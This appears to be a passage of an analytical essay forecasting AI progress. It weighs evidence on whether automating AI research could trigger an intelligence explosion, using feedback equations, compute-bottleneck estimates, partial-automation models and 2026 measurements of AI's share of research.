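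Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would hardly interrupt the trend. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer mainly because companies had to scale up training, and they now have the computers to do that quickly. He expects AI companies to switch methods only when language models stop improving, and he expects progress to continue from that level at about the same rate. Byrnes expects a sharp break instead, because a much more efficient algorithm would not have to follow the old relationship between computation and performance.

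### The evidence of steady progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. The table gives the best scores from three Epoch AI pages: *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated), *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and a 2026 data insight on the index.

| Model | Date | Score | Average rise per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
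| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 points |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 points |

These intervals are too few to show a smooth acceleration. Using data from more models, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later estimate puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So progress sped up once and has been fairly steady since.

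Alexander sees a related change around 2024 in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He connects it with *test-time compute*, which lets a model do more computation before it answers. He doesn't regard this as the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted in his criticism of Cotra's forecast, and sees no sign of one by 2026. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come sooner than the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better. Alexander thinks the first part of that prediction has held up well.

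The steady rise fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. It also counts against sceptics of language models, who have often said the models would never do a particular task that they then did a year or two later. But the index measures existing systems, so an undiscovered design wouldn't affect it until someone built it. Byrnes, too, would expect language models to improve steadily before that design is discovered.

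The absence of a sudden breakthrough so far is only weak evidence that none is coming. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave equal odds to gradual progress and to the existence of a decisive design, which would take an average of 15 years to find at a constant hazard. The chance of six years without the discovery was then 67 per cent if the design existed and 100 per cent if it didn't. If it hadn't been found by 2026, the forecaster should still give a 40 per cent chance that it exists.

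## Forecasts in which AI systems do the searching

In the forecasts so far, the search rate depends on people, money and the price of computation, but not on what the search has already found. That changes if AI systems do AI research. Each software improvement then lets the same computers do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. The effect on the wait depends on whether the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the research workforce.

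### The feedback equation

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of computers can do, and let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is then

*δR*^*λ* / *A*^*β*,

where *δ* is a constant, *λ* is the duplication exponent described earlier, and *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, *R* rises in step with *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, slows down if it is smaller, and continues at a constant percentage rate if they are equal.

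*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same condition and describes two ways in which better software adds research effort. A company can run more copies of a system if each copy takes less computation to run, and it can train a more capable system if training takes less computation.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example on each side of the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once there are enough papers, software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many researchers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the slowing case, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case.

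| Researchers | Papers for the next doubling, slowing case | Time | Papers for the next doubling, accelerating case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.75 | 0.8 months |

Improvements become harder to find in both cases, but in the accelerating case the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. All the later doublings would then fit within eight months, after which software would be infinitely good. That can't happen, so the equation must fail at some point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that such growth usually slows long before it reaches infinity, but that nobody knows when it would slow in AI research.

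The ratio *λ*/*β* is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. It is the inverse of the ratio given earlier for chips and crops, so it is about 5 for chips and 0.2 to 0.33 for crops. In the record model with a Pareto tail, *β* is the tail's exponent, so without duplication, progress accelerates if designs twice as good are less than twice as rare.

Suppose AI systems searching for a decisive design have made a million attempts, now make 100,000 a year, and never repeat one.

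| *λ*/*β* | Wait if success takes 100 million attempts in total | Wait if it takes a billion |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 990 years | 9,990 years |
| 0.5 | 180 years | 612 years |
| 1 | 46 years | 69 years |
| 2 | 9.9 years | 9.99 years |

If the ratio is 2, making the problem ten times as difficult delays success by only about a month. When the ratio is above one, the forecast therefore depends much less on the problem's difficulty than on whether the ratio stays above one until the discovery.

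### Forethought's estimate

Forethought estimated this ratio from periods when people did the research, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Its main evidence is an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition from 2012 to 2022, with the number of researchers in the field as the measure of effort.

| Field | Central estimate of *λ*/*β* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90 per cent range 0.8 to 2.4) |
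| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and reward, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. The typical algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent.

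Forethought raised the estimate to a range of 1 to 4 to allow for improvements not captured in these data, such as better prompts and entirely new abilities. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computation was growing throughout these periods and may account for some of the improvement. The image recognition estimate is also limited because it measures how much computation training takes, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computation running them takes.

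Forethought expects the first systems that can do all AI research to cut software's doubling time from about six months to one or two months. A company could run millions of copies of such a system on the computers that trained it. But if each copy needed thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one second, ten million copies would at first do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

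If the first doubling takes one month and hardware stays fixed, a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, takes 3.3 months with a ratio of 2, ten months with a ratio of 1, and 85 years with a ratio of 0.5. Forethought's range is therefore compatible with almost any date. Forethought considers an explosion at least fairly likely if hardware stays fixed, but says nobody can be confident either way.

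### The shortage of computation

An AI system can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but a computer still has to run it. If computation is scarce, adding more AI systems may only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run.

The strength of this objection depends on how well labour can replace computation, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. When labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computation, companies use about *σ* per cent more computation per researcher. Suppose the two inputs start with equal weight and the amount of computation is fixed. Having a thousand times as many researchers then multiplies research effort by 266 if *σ* is 2, by 32 if it is 1, and by just under 2 if it is 0.5.

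When *σ* is below one, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Software progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also make progress accelerate indefinitely, which seems unlikely.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* in two ways from data on staff, wages and computation at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two methods gave opposite answers.

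| What counts as the second input, besides labour | Estimate of *σ* | Can labour replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2.58 | Yes, easily |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero | Hardly at all |

Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if computation could replace labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a larger share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that labour could not easily replace experiments.

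Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had only one source for research computation, a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. That puts the ratio of research to training at nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu used one to three.

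Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same computers. This helps if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to grow in step with the largest models, because better algorithms increase the effective size of those models by the same factor.

Companies may be able to avoid large experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. If tests on that scale are always good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size, but it gains this advantage only once. For progress to keep accelerating, the necessary tests would have to keep shrinking relative to the full-sized model.

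Training time is another obstacle, because a large model can take months to train. Similarly, a parallel search can't take less time than a single test. Forethought replies that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train a model effectively ten times as large in a third of the time. Retraining would then delay an explosion but probably not prevent it.

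### More attempts and better-chosen ones

AI systems doing research could also get more out of a fixed number of experiments. Forethought suggests that they could find bugs before an experiment begins, concentrate on the most promising ideas, and stop an experiment as soon as its result is clear.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published a forecasting model that treats *research taste*, the ability to choose valuable experiments, as a separate input. The model calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments by research taste. The number of experiments depends on both coding labour and computation, so the available computation eventually limits what faster coding alone can achieve. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable without using more computation.

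In the basic model, running more experiments raises the search rate, and better taste raises the success density among the designs tried. If computation limits the number of experiments, better software can speed up further progress only by improving taste. With a *λ*/*β* of 2, progress accelerates if each doubling of software makes the average experiment at least 41 per cent more valuable. With a ratio of 1.4, the threshold is 64 per cent.

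Taste also has a limit, because in a search for a design that either works or doesn't, the success density can't exceed one. If one candidate in 200,000 works, better choices can make the search at most 200,000 times as fast. AI systems may also be worst at judging the designs that matter most, those unlike anything anyone has tested.

### When AI can do only some of the research

The feedback equation assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead assumes that AI takes over research tasks one after another, but never quite all of them. It distinguishes *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computation.

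An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same computers have to cover all of them.

The tasks that still need people limit research effort, however much computation is available. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how well one task can replace another, a company whose AI can do half of all tasks can increase its research effort at most 5.9-fold. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, the maximum is 366-fold, because all the human researchers can work on the remaining tenth.

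Tadepalli calculates a ratio like *λ*/*β* for each kind of improvement, and both have to exceed one.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

He bases the capability estimate on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR finds that the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. To convert this into a share of research tasks, he assumes that the time people need for tasks follows a Pareto tail.

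An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, and existing estimates of how fast it improves differ tenfold. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

The 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion by any particular date. The estimate leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training, so it does not address the objection that researchers would be waiting for test results. If that objection is correct, the probability of an explosion is below 49 per cent.

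### How much research AI did in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

Having AI do a larger share of research tasks doesn't necessarily make progress much faster. If Claude could do 26 per cent of them alone, Tadepalli's formula would allow at most a 2.2-fold increase in research effort, even with unlimited computation. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

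Cunningham and colleagues collect other measurements, most of which also come from AI companies.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported from using AI | About fourfold |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported to METR | 1.4-fold to twofold |
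| Share of OpenAI's research computation that runs AI coding systems | Up 100-fold in six months |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 64 per cent in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025 |

Most of these figures measure the amount of work done. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a company can write eight times as much code without running eight times as many useful experiments. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in what the company spends on AI labour, not what it gets in return, and that spending may have started from a very small share.

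Only the last row concerns the quality of choices, and it suggests that taste is improving. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than carrying out a whole project well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

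Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, but the experiment suggests that automating the engineering may increase the number of attempts much more than the number of good results.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use such measurements to judge whether AI progress could already accelerate without more people or computing power. They multiply three numbers, and the feedback sustains itself if the product exceeds one.

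| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency divided by growth of research effort | 1, because both roughly triple each year |
| Proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | Unknown |
| Extra points on the index when software efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7 | 6.5 |

The product exceeds one if each extra point on the index increases research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported came entirely over those 16 points, it comes to about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the total gain would have been more than ninefold.

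Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures what people achieve at their own work, and labour is only one input to research.

But the conclusion also depends on how fast software efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement per year and cite other estimates, including 2.5-fold and tenfold. The table shows the product of the three numbers for each rate, assuming research effort triples every year.

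| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Product if AI has made research four times as productive | Product if twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If the highest estimates of both efficiency growth and productivity are right, the feedback is already self-sustaining. Efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, so measuring it better would do more to settle the question than another survey of engineers. AI companies could help by publishing how much computation they use to train each model.

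Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. With a product of 0.56, an improvement from extra people or computation leads to a further improvement 56 per cent as large, which leads to another 56 per cent as large as that, and so on. The total is eventually 2.3 times the original. With a product of 0.28, the total is 1.4 times the original, which is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that AI has not doubled the pace.

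A forecaster therefore can't tell from speed alone whether progress sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point and adds that a system can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. It also shows that companies can cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose two similar companies each have a product of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 by learning from each other. Each then has a total of 1.1, which is above the threshold, but measurements inside either company would not detect the acceleration unless they included what it learns from the other.

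### From a threshold to a date

How strong the feedback is and when AI will be able to do the research are separate questions. For the timing, Cunningham and colleagues cite a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026 he gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

In a METR study from August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective computation would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with a strong record in forecasting. Both groups answered before the measurements of 2026, so these figures may be out of date. They are also compatible with Clark's forecast, because an AI system could build its successor without tripling the growth rate of effective computation.

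Suppose Clark's system arrives at the end of 2028 and software then doubles within a month. With fixed hardware and a *λ*/*β* of 2, software would be a thousand times better by about April 2029. With a ratio of 0.5, feedback alone would take until 2114 to produce the same improvement. But hardware probably wouldn't stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, larger investments and better algorithms together increase effective computation about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold by the end of 2031 without any acceleration.

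If that growth in investment continues, strong feedback brings the thousandfold gain forward by less than three years. The feedback matters much more if investment stops growing before the gain is reached, because software would then have to provide nearly all further progress.

Even rapid improvement in software may not produce AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones needed for most other work. AI systems may first improve quickly in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, while their other abilities improve slowly for lack of data.

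Improvement in one part of AI development can also stall when another part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they make that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Forecasting AGI from this feedback therefore requires assuming that AI systems can improve every process that would otherwise hold the search back.
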